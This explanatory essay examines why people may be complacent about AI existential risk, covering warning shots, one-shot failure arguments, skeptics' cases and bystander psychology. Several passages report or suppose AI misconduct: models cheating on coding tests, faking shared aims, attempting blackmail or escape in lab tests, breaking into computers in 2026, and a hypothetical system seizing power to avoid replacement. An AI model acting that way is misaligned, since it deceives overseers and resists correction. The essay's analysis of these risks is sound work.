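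It can also be hard to tell that AI contributed to a disaster. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 post that argues against waiting for such events, considers a pandemic that someone creates with an AI model's help. The deaths would be shocking, but scientists still have not settled where COVID-19 came from, and a virus designed with AI might look natural. The company that ran the model could search its records, but it might not have kept them or might prefer to hide what it found, and the culprit might have spread the work over several accounts and models. A cyberattack would probably be easier to trace, since the speed of the work can reveal an AI agent.

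People could also identify AI as the cause and still draw the wrong lesson. In *Will there be warning shots?*, another page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that a terrorist makes a biological weapon by tricking an AI model into helping. AI companies might answer that the model was too dumb to see through the trick, so the world needs smarter models. The 2026 post describes a similar answer after attackers used Anthropic's Claude in a hacking campaign in 2025. Anthropic argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defending against such attacks. That may well be true, but it means a warning about AI can become a reason to build more of it.

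*The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* makes the related complaint that the definition of a warning shot is circular, because people call an event a warning shot only if it convinces them. Someone who promises to worry about AI after a warning shot has therefore promised very little. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction?* proposes a more definite test, whether more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. When its author asked a researcher what would change his mind, the researcher said he would need to see an AI take control of a data center. The author thought that would probably be too late. Dario Amodei's position is milder. He thinks there is a decent chance that governments will eventually need to do much more, but *Preparing for a Warning Shot* quotes him as saying that this will depend on "stronger evidence" of imminent danger.

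The last condition is that institutions have enough time to act. Carlsmith points out that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, yet the problem was still growing when he wrote. Companies can recall a product quickly, but laws and treaties take years, and AI could improve a great deal while governments negotiate. Competition makes the delay more dangerous, because careful developers may lose ground to careless ones in the meantime.

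These conditions also conflict somewhat. Corrective feedback requires harm to grow slowly enough for people to keep up, but people often get used to things that grow slowly. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* therefore lists suddenness and surprise among the features of an effective warning. It points out that drones and ground robots have taken over more and more of the fighting in Ukraine without any single moment that shocked the world.

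Whether institutions act may depend less on the size of a technical failure than on how ordinary people experience it. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security community remember it. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They did not damage the pipeline, but the company shut it down, drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and the White House got involved.

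A sudden shock can change policy. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* describes how the Soviet satellite Sputnik startled Americans in October 1957. Most had been vaguely aware of the Soviet atom bomb, hydrogen bomb and long-range missile test, but these had not made a deep impression. Sputnik supports the view that institutions act once a danger is visible, but it also set off a space race. A similar reaction to a rival country's AI could lead governments to hurry when they should be careful.

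### Whether there would be a second attempt

Yudkowsky's more basic objection is that the failure that matters most would leave nobody able to learn from it. He wrote in *AGI Ruin* that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* explains that the online resources for his book with Soares divide AI development into "Before", when AI systems are too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from correcting them, and "After", when they could kill everyone if they preferred to. Developers have to give an AI system the right aims Before, and those aims have to survive After, in conditions that nobody could safely test.

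*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares building a superintelligence to launching a space probe. NASA launched Mars Observer in 1992, on a mission that cost $813 million, and lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapors leaked through a valve during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Eleven months in space are hard to reproduce on the ground, and nobody could go and repair the probe. NASA could use what it learned to build another one, but people who had lost control of the world to a superintelligence could not try again.

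The best reply is that people can learn a lot before the first critical attempt. According to a comment on the same post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accused Yudkowsky of blurring the claim that developers must succeed on that attempt with the claim that they can learn nothing useful from earlier experiments and failures. A surgeon's first operation on a living patient is critical for that patient, but it goes much better if the surgeon has practiced on simulators and watched other operations.

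Clara Collier, who reviewed the book, made a similar point. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a rebuttal, quotes her as saying that if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal." Each new model would then differ only a little from the one before, so most of what developers had learned about the old model would apply to the new one.

Continuous progress helps, but it does not guarantee a warning. Someone walking out onto a frozen lake also takes small steps, and the ice may thin gradually, but they are safe only if it creaks well before it breaks. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether dangerous aims show up in systems still too weak to act on them successfully.

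Institutions might see the danger in time to act, because an AI system could have a reason to try to seize power early. For example, a system might have a 10% chance of succeeding today but expect its company to replace it next year with a stronger model that has different goals. It may decide that 10% is the best chance it will ever get, and try. The attempt would probably fail and give people a very clear warning, but there is a 10% chance it would succeed.

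There may also never be a single critical moment. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) ties such a moment to the first point, if there is one, at which AI systems could overpower humanity. In an earlier report, Carlsmith expected a world with such systems to have better defenses than today's, some of them using trustworthy AI. If those defenses improved as quickly as the systems they guard against, that point might never come.

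### What AI failures have looked like so far

AI failures so far mostly fit the hopeful account. Developers and outside researchers have seen models cheat on coding problems, pretend to share their trainers' aims and, in laboratory tests, try to blackmail their operators or escape from their servers. These failures appeared while the models were too weak to do great harm, and researchers published their findings. The break-ins that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in 2026 were worse, but still far short of a catastrophe. Barnett's argument predicts roughly this pattern, in which problems appear early and grow gradually.

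In August 2025, before the disclosures about the break-ins, Yudkowsky and Soares accepted that the failures were visible but described humanity's reaction as "a collective shrug". Each incident was easy to excuse because the models misbehaved only some of the time, in artificial situations, and might have been playing a role. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the next, slightly more competent escape attempt to seem like old news.

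Critics of this view also doubt that developers learn enough from the failures they see. After a fire killed three astronauts during a test of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. They could do this because they understood every part of the spacecraft. AI developers usually respond to bad behavior by retraining the model until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out exactly what produced it. That is probably good enough for a model that flatters its users too much, but it would be a poor way to deal with one that hides its aims, because a model that had learned to hide them better would also seem to have improved.

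## The case that calm about AI risk is reasonable

Many skeptics do not take the danger from AI seriously, and their case is the most direct answer to the charge of complacency. A 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth means 8 million expected deaths, while a 1-in-a-billion chance means eight. Someone who believes the lower figure can reasonably think that extra money would save more lives if it went to road safety instead of AI safety.

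### Missing consensus and missing cases

Bloomberg's editors argued for calm in an October 2026 editorial, which The Korea Times also ran under the title *AI's risks are no reason for panic*. They wrote that reviews such as the International AI Safety Report and the Stanford AI Index show no expert consensus behind the extinction scenarios. Experts do disagree. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Yann LeCun puts the chance of doom at 0%, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton at about 50% and Eliezer Yudkowsky at almost 100%.

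Surveys of larger groups give lower numbers than Hinton's. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' mean estimate of the chance of extinction within 100 years was 14.4%. The typical researcher may have given a much lower figure, because a few very high answers can raise a mean. For example, if nine people said 5% and one said 99%, the mean would also be 14.4%. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) mentions an earlier survey in which the median estimate for outcomes such as extinction was 5%.

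Disagreement alone is a weak reason for calm. Suppose ten engineers inspect a bridge and three of them expect it to collapse this winter. The city would not keep the bridge open just because the engineers disagree. A skeptic can answer that engineers have earned this trust, because bridges have collapsed before and engineers know why. Nobody can check AI researchers' estimates of extinction risk against past cases.

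Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), argue that the unknowns multiply so quickly in longer forecasts that planning around them is impractical. They compare the fear of extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely his existence seems, because unbelievers might face eternal damnation. By this reasoning, even a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else. People do not set priorities this way. Countries spend little on deflecting asteroids, for example, because a strike is improbable.

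This is a fair reply to arguments that rely on infinite losses, but 8 million expected deaths is a finite number. It is only as reliable as the 1-in-1,000 estimate behind it, and without past cases nobody can show that the estimate is too high or too low. A skeptic who favors a very low estimate therefore needs a separate reason to believe it.

Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligent system would presumably want to keep people alive because AI depends on them for electricity, chips and repairs. It could do without people only if machines ran the whole economy, from mining to chip factories, and each step toward such an economy would give them a chance to stop.

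Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, doubt that these checkpoints would work. They think a superintelligence could raise money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems and copy itself to many places before anyone could shut it down. This reply assumes the very abilities that skeptics find implausible. Their worry about the period before superintelligence is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't assume that the machines have unusual abilities. People would have to recognize that they were about to build something dangerous, then all agree not to build it. No leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, called for in 2023.

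### Ordinary faults and interested parties

Bloomberg's editors did not accept the 2026 incidents, in which AI systems broke into other organizations' computers, as the missing evidence. They wrote that follow-up analyses had traced the incidents mainly to flaws in oversight and engineering, which companies can reduce with known practices such as stronger sandboxes (closed environments for running software safely) and constant monitoring. They also wrote that hackers who used AI had mostly done familiar things faster or with more sophistication.

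That is a good reason to doubt that the models had mysterious new powers. But weak security does not explain why an AI system would try to get out, and people who fear a loss of control worry mostly about systems that try. The harm can also be severe even when the cause is ordinary. For example, damaged wiring probably started the fire that killed the Apollo 1 astronauts.

Some skeptics argue that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as carelessness or malice, so people should work on those failings instead of studying superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the argument becomes trivial if every mistake counts as a human failing, because the same would be true of any technology. The argument also leaves open which failings matter most, and answering that may require studying the worst cases.

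Bloomberg's editors opposed panic but still wanted a larger government response. They wanted Congress to clarify who is liable for harm, pay for more testing of high-risk models, and require companies to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents confidentially.

Another reason for suspicion is that the people warning about AI often work for the companies that sell it. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), discusses the reaction to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic and wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10%. Ball was dismayed that journalists assumed the builders must know best and rarely asked where these claims came from. He thinks the industry has cultivated a myth of geniuses whose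 inventions are beyond most people's understanding, and that claiming those inventions could end the world makes the geniuses seem even more impressive. He would rather challenge this story than argue over the probabilities.

The companies' interests are a reason to check their warnings, but they don't settle whether the warnings are true. Interests can also make people less willing to acknowledge risks. Tegmark blamed researchers' dependence on industry money for their reluctance to take the danger seriously, and Swoboda and colleagues note that tobacco and energy executives usually played down the risks of their products. Ball's suspicion fits a chief executive looking for investors better than it fits Coxon, or Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers.

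### AI as normal technology

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, have developed the skeptical case furthest, in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge. In a later guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they explained that they did not mean AI's effects would be trivial or easy to predict.

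They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and diffusion, the spread of a technology through society. Diffusion is usually slow. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize their workers to gain much from it.

Safety concerns slow the spread of AI further. One American company sold hospitals an AI tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures like this to keep organizations cautious about using AI for important decisions.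 If they are right, institutions will have the decades they need to find and correct faults.

Their figures on AI use are already old. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Anthropic's rapid growth since then suggests adoption may have sped up, though a company can buy a lot of AI without reorganizing itself around it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect businesses to keep people in control of AI, because a poorly controlled system would make too many mistakes to be worth using. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the leader. Cruise moved more aggressively, lost its license and was due to close in 2025, while Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor still see a need for regulation, because meatpackers, mine owners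 and steamboat companies all competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the costs.

They answer the fear of AI with dangerous aims by arguing that a system would have to prove itself in small jobs before anyone trusted it with large ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run a factory.

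A deceptive system might behave well in small jobs so that it is trusted with large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it lying, and limits on what it can reach would contain the damage if detection failed. How reassuring this is depends on whether detection will improve faster than deception, which nobody yet knows. Increasing trust gradually also controls only the access that people give an AI system, and nobody had given the models in the 2026 break-ins permission to enter those computers.

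Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its makers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk. They think research could show whether the danger is real, and they don't use the word to mean "improbable". The asteroid YR4 posed a similar kind of risk. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, a figure that reflected the limits of their measurements of a path that was already set. Nobody would have called them complacent, because they kept observing the asteroid, which could improve those measurements. The chance of a nuclear war is different, because it depends on decisions that people have not yet made. Since Narayanan and Kapoor think research could reduce the uncertainty about misaligned AI, they want governments to make that a priority.

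*AI is not normal technology* argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this would not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

### Resilience in place of prevention

Slow diffusion is much less reassuring about misuse. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson revisited whether AI is normal. Kapoor and Narayanan, replying in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), wrote that he agreed with them about jobs but thought the dangers could justify governments stopping companies from selling some AI products. They conceded that a criminal need not wait for hospitals and factories to reorganize before using AI to do harm. The danger from misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders.

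They would rather build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, than keep powerful AI out of people's hands. A request to a model for a persuasive email usually doesn't reveal whether the sender is a marketer or a scammer, so they would put most of the effort into spam filters, secure browsers and training for users. To defend against biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

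Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions would gain only a few months, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. Governments would need ever more intrusive powers to maintain the restrictions. For years, programs have been far better than people at finding some software flaws, and defenders have used those programs to repair their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a short delay might help defenders, but they are less confident that anyone is using the time. Schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended, and Kapoor and Narayanan call governments' efforts on resilience "underwhelming".

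Given that admission, someone can share their doubts about superintelligence and still think the response to misuse is complacent and smaller than the danger warrants. A government that cited their work as a reason to do nothing would be ignoring most of their advice.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some skeptics go further and say that alarm about extinction is itself harmful. Richards and colleagues argue that because legislatures can pass only so many laws and researchers can study only so many problems, concern about a rogue superintelligence may draw attention away from surveillance, biased decisions, disinformation and lost jobs. They do not want research on extinction to stop, but they object to making extinction risk a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

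Hoes and Gilardi tested whether this happens in ordinary readers. They ran three online experiments in 2024, each with different participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times so that the items would differ in content but not in style.

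Participants then rated what AI could do and, in the later experiments, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In February they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause such harms by 0.18 points, although the evidence for this effect was weaker in June.

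The best evidence of distraction came in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correcting for the large number of comparisons, the drop just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. There was no such drop in the larger June experiment, where people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

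Hoes and Gilardi give good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias or lost jobs. They did not test the effects of years of coverage, or examine the decisions of legislators, universities and charities, which are the main concerns of Richards and colleagues.

Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that talk of extinction has distracted politicians from AI's present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws against deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. One would expect the reverse if talk of extinction had crowded out present harms there. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as more distant dangers. These examples do not rule out distraction, since nobody knows what politicians would have done if no one had mentioned extinction.

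Conflicts over particular rules seem more plausible. Richards and colleagues note that a ban on publishing powerful models might help contain a superintelligence, but would also make AI less transparent and could strengthen monopolies. Someone who doubts the danger of superintelligence has a good reason to oppose that ban, even if newspapers can easily cover both subjects.

### What AI researchers know about the danger

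Some skeptics have studied the arguments for AI risk, while others barely know them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out how much this familiarity matters. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds were academic researchers, and about 9% worked on AI safety.

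The respondents' answers formed two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always turn them off. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control. Overall, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% thought the risks were overstated but should still concern researchers.

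Many respondents did not know basic ideas from AI safety. Field asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as survival, because those things help with almost any goal. Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Field also asked about "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew that idea well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AI systems that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

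Field suggests, plausibly, that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, so the worry may come before the knowledge. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was also weak, at −0.23, which means that one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Most respondents did not know the term, but 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what it means. The response rate was about 10%, and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship program, so the exact percentages may not hold for AI researchers in general.

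The survey is more useful for deciding how much weight to give a particular skeptic. LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor know the arguments for catastrophe and say which steps they reject, as LeCun did in the podcast study, so their confidence is some evidence about those arguments. A researcher who says that people can simply turn AI off, without having considered why a system might try to prevent it, may also be right, but their confidence is not evidence about that risk.

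But explaining the arguments may not change many minds. Field had participants read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology or AI and one an ordinary news article about preventing misuse. Their views moved slightly toward concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and he found no significant difference between the effects of the warnings and the news article.

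## The case that everyone leaves AI risk to someone else

People who think AI could cause a catastrophe, and who doubt that markets or governments will prevent it, may still do nothing because they assume someone better placed is already working on the problem. This assumption is often sensible, since nobody has time to look into every danger. An airline passenger doesn't inspect the wings before takeoff, because mechanics know far more about wings and can lose their licenses for neglecting them.

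The assumption that someone else is handling AI risk fails if everyone makes it, and people can come to make it in different ways. Some understand the danger and hope that others will take on the burden of dealing with it, which economists call free riding. Others never find out how serious the danger is, because knowing would make no difference to their own lives. Others worry in private but take everyone else's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong. The remedy depends on the cause. A free rider needs a reason to contribute, while someone misled by other people's calm may only need to learn what they really think.

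### Free riding

In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), the sociologist Andreas Diekmann analyzed a simple form of the problem. Suppose a water pipe bursts under a street at night. One call to the water company would save every household $100 of damage, but the caller would have to spend an hour on hold, which anyone would pay $20 to avoid. Every neighbor wants somebody to call but would prefer that someone else do it.

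Assume that the neighbors are alike and cannot consult each other. If they all expected someone else to call, nobody would, and if they all planned to call, each would do better to go back to sleep. The only stable way for them all to behave alike is for each to call with a certain probability. Let n be the number of neighbors and q the chance that any one of them stays in bed. Calling is worth $100 − $20 = $80 for certain. Staying in bed is worth $100 unless the other n − 1 neighbors all stay in bed too, which has a probability of q^(n−1). People will leave the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same to them, so:

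80 = 100 × (1 − q^(n−1))

So q^(n−1) = 0.2, which gives q = 0.2^(1/(n−1)). The chance that all n neighbors stay in bed is q^n, or 0.2^(n/(n−1)). In other cases, 0.2 becomes what each person loses by acting divided by what each gains if someone acts.

| Neighbors | Chance that each one calls | Chance that nobody calls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 19.7% |

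As the group grows, the chance that nobody calls approaches 20% but never reaches it. A neighbor will call only if there is at least a 20% chance that nobody else will, and in a large group, one more person staying in bed hardly changes that chance.

Even on a very long street, somebody still calls about four times out of five. If calling cost only $1, the chance that nobody calls would stay below 1%. The neighbors could also agree in advance on who should call, much as a town does when it hires firefighters.

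No one person can make AI safe by acting alone. Reducing the risk takes many researchers and officials and a lot of money, so it is more like buying a shared streetlight, which each household does best not to pay for, whatever its neighbors do. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper written with AI assistance, applies this reasoning to the race to develop AI. It draws on the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who showed in 1980 that people can fail to cooperate in such situations even when they fully understand the harm they are doing together. The comparison is weaker for developers who think that winning the race might kill them, since racing may not be their best response to every choice their rivals could make.

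Free riding also depends on how much people care about strangers. Suppose a $1 billion program would reduce the chance of human extinction by 1 in 10,000, and a teacher could give it $1,000. Her gift would reduce her own chance of dying by 1 in 10 billion. If she valued her life at $10 million, that would be worth a tenth of a cent to her. But across 8 billion people, the gift would save 0.8 lives on average. A purely selfish person would keep the money, while someone who cared even moderately about other people would think the gift well worth making. Free riding is therefore a better explanation of why most people give nothing than of why a few give a great deal.

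### Beliefs that cost nothing

A free rider knows that there is a problem, but many people don't, and the economist Bryan Caplan explained why in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). Suppose a voter has a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding an election, and the better candidate would make her $1,000 better off. Voting correctly is worth a hundredth of a cent to her, so spending a weekend studying tax policy would waste her time. She also loses almost nothing by believing whatever is pleasant or popular among her friends. Caplan calls this "rational irrationality". People take more care when their mistakes would affect them more, so the same voter would probably check the brakes before buying a used car.

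The same argument applies to AI. A nurse could spend 50 hours reading about AI risk and be no safer for it. The reading might frighten her or make her seem strange to her colleagues. She loses nothing by ignoring the subject, even if the danger is enormous.

Shareholders have a small additional motive to believe that AI is safe. Someone with $20,000 invested in AI companies might feel obliged to sell if he decided they were reckless. He would give up any future profits, and his sale would not change the companies' plans. If he believes that the critics are exaggerating, he can keep the shares with a clear conscience.

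Employees of AI companies have much more influence, but also much stronger reasons to ignore the risk. An engineer might earn $500,000 a year for work that raises the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If she valued her life at $10 million, the added risk to her would be equivalent to losing only $10. Across the world's population, though, that added risk amounts to an average of 8,000 deaths. Ignoring it is "rational" only in the narrow sense that it suits her, which does not morally excuse it.

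Caplan's theory is weak here because it predicts only that people will hold beliefs they find comfortable or useful, not that they will be calm. Someone whose friends all fear AI can also become afraid without giving anything up. The theory is therefore compatible with the polls in which most Americans say they are worried, and it helps explain why their worry leads to so little action. It is not evidence that either the worried or the calm are right. It also doesn't easily explain why some people make real personal sacrifices for their beliefs. According to *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, an autumn 2026 newsletter by the commentator thezvi, Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google although he enjoyed his work, because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper and he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

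### "It's happening whether I do it or not"

The engineer might reply that her company would replace her if she resigned. That would greatly reduce her responsibility. If her replacement did 95% as much to raise the risk, her resignation would prevent 400 deaths on average instead of 8,000. That is still many deaths, and every engineer at the company can make the same argument. Each may be right that one resignation would change little, but if they all stay for that reason, the company will still have all the engineers it needs.

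Elon Musk has made this argument about himself. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, another page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes him as saying in June 2025 that he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realized that "it's happening whether I do it or not." He decided he would rather be a participant than a spectator. Musk owns an AI company, so his choice could matter much more than an engineer's.

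Yudkowsky and Soares think such reasoning contributes to the race to build superintelligence, but that people who like cynical explanations exaggerate its role. They give more weight to ordinary self-deception. In their view, researchers have become used to risks that would horrify a bridge engineer, and are too attached to hopeful ideas about how to control AI. They also suspect that many company leaders who talk about extinction have never really felt that it could happen to them and their families. They have met many of the people involved, but this is still a guess about what others feel in private.

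Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, described a different motive. He had moved there from OpenAI because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. According to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, he said people at Anthropic think nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves despite the risks. This is nearly the opposite of assuming that someone else is handling the problem.

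The result may still be dangerous. If several companies each think only they can be trusted, all of them will race, and each will see the others' speed as proof that it was right. Coxon asked researchers at the companies whether they should keep their heads down because it was happening anyway, or use the moment to demand different conditions. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish report that reproduces his statement at length, says he thought joining the race required extraordinary confidence that no better path existed. He was optimistic that American companies could agree on the pace of development, but less optimistic about avoiding a global race. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if people who say China will build superintelligence if America doesn't sincerely thought it would be horrible whichever country built it, they would at least raise the idea of a treaty.

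### Smoke in the waiting room

People can also fail to act because they misread each other. In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students at Columbia University fill out a questionnaire in a small room. After a few minutes, smoke began to come in through a wall vent. The researchers watched to see who would leave to report it within six minutes.

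Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Others sat with two actors who looked at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing, and only 10% of these students reported it. When three real students sat together, somebody reported the smoke in 38% of the groups. If each of the three had been as likely to report it as a student who was alone, whatever the others did, somebody would have done so in 98% of the groups, because the chance of all three failing would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2%.

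Students who stayed in the room offered harmless explanations for the smoke, such as steam or vapor from the air conditioning. Each had probably tried to look calm while checking whether the other two were alarmed, and saw that they looked calm too. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

In a second experiment, *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), students could not see whether others looked calm. Each sat alone and joined an intercom discussion in which the other voices were recordings. One speaker seemed to have a seizure. Among students who thought only they could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. This fell to 62% when they thought one other person was listening, and to 31% when they thought four others were. Darley and Latané attributed the drop to diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person feels less obliged to act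 when others could act too.

The victim was not necessarily worse off, however. If five people each had a 31% chance of helping, the chance that at least one would help was 84%, almost the same as with a single listener. The extra people made up for each person's weaker sense of duty, but in the smoke experiment they didn't come close to making up for the effect of seeing others stay calm. This suggests that a crowd is most likely to fail to act when its members can see each other doing nothing. Both experiments were small, though, with only eight groups of three students in the smoke-filled room.

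Later research is more encouraging. Peter Fischer and colleagues, in *The Bystander-Effect* (2011), combined 105 results covering more than 7,700 people. The presence of others reduced helping by a moderate amount, about a third of a standard deviation. The reduction was smaller when the situation was clearly dangerous, and when the other bystanders were real participants instead of actors told to do nothing.

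For *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. In about nine conflicts out of ten, at least one bystander did something to help. Someone was more likely to intervene when more people were present.

Crowds therefore do not usually ignore emergencies. But a street fight is much easier to recognize than the danger from AI. Everyone can see the victim, and someone who steps in knows what he is trying to do and can soon tell whether it worked. AI risk is more like the smoke, since nobody is sure what it means and even experts disagree.

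### Calm faces among AI researchers

Yudkowsky used the smoke experiment in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued that a fire alarm helps even when people have already noticed smoke, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can all leave without looking foolish. He did not expect any such signal for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. He thought people would keep glancing at each other until it was too late, and anyone who reacted early would seem to be overreacting.

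The comparison is limited because there was no fire in the experiment, and the students who explained the smoke away came to no harm. Supporters of the charge of complacency rarely mention this. Latané and Darley showed that people's reactions depend heavily on the reactions of those around them, so other people's calm is poor evidence of safety, though that doesn't mean there is danger.

In *Facing AI extinction*, an essay New Scientist published in April 2023, the AI researcher David Krueger described how he had trusted other researchers' judgment about AI risk. He knew the argument that AI systems might seek power and resist being shut down, but assumed that other researchers had good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, he concluded that their reasons were mainly cultural and historical. Several waves of excitement about AI had ended in disappointment, so by 2012 most researchers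 had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and were working on narrower tasks such as driving. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers dismissed it as science fiction, often without knowing the arguments.

Krueger's explanation fits Field's survey, in which most AI researchers had barely heard of a central idea in AI safety. But he describes only one career, and a researcher who checked the same assumption and found that his colleagues' reasons were good would have had little need to write about it. Most of the colleagues Krueger describes also seem to have been sincerely unworried, so they are a poor example of pluralistic ignorance, which requires people to hide their fears. Anyone who relied on their calm would still have been misled.

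Coxon's description of AI companies in 2026 fits better. According to Yeniçağ, he said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to seem reasonable in the press but admit their fears in private. The newsletter by thezvi makes a similar claim about ordinary staff, saying that current employees face cultural pressure to stay quiet and sometimes lack permission to speak. It notes that most of the people who discussed extinction in interviews by the research group Palisade were former employees. If these accounts are right, outsiders see less worry than there is.

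On the other hand, the leaders of several AI companies have been warning publicly about extinction since 2023, which would be surprising if everyone were hiding their worry to appear calm. Pluralistic ignorance was probably a better explanation for silence in 2015, when, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, anyone who raised the subject seriously got puzzled looks. A survey could test whether it still applies by asking people how worried they are and how worried they think others are. If they consistently underestimate each other's worry, publishing the results might do more good than another warning.

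### How many people are working on it

People are working on AI risk, so the belief that someone else is handling it is partly true. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on related work such as policy, compared with 300 and 100 in 2022. The post lists organizations in the field and estimates the staff of each from public information. The author later acknowledged missing some organizations that a reader pointed out, so the 2025 total of 1,100 is probably too low. Some of the apparent growth may also come from including organizations that the earlier count missed.

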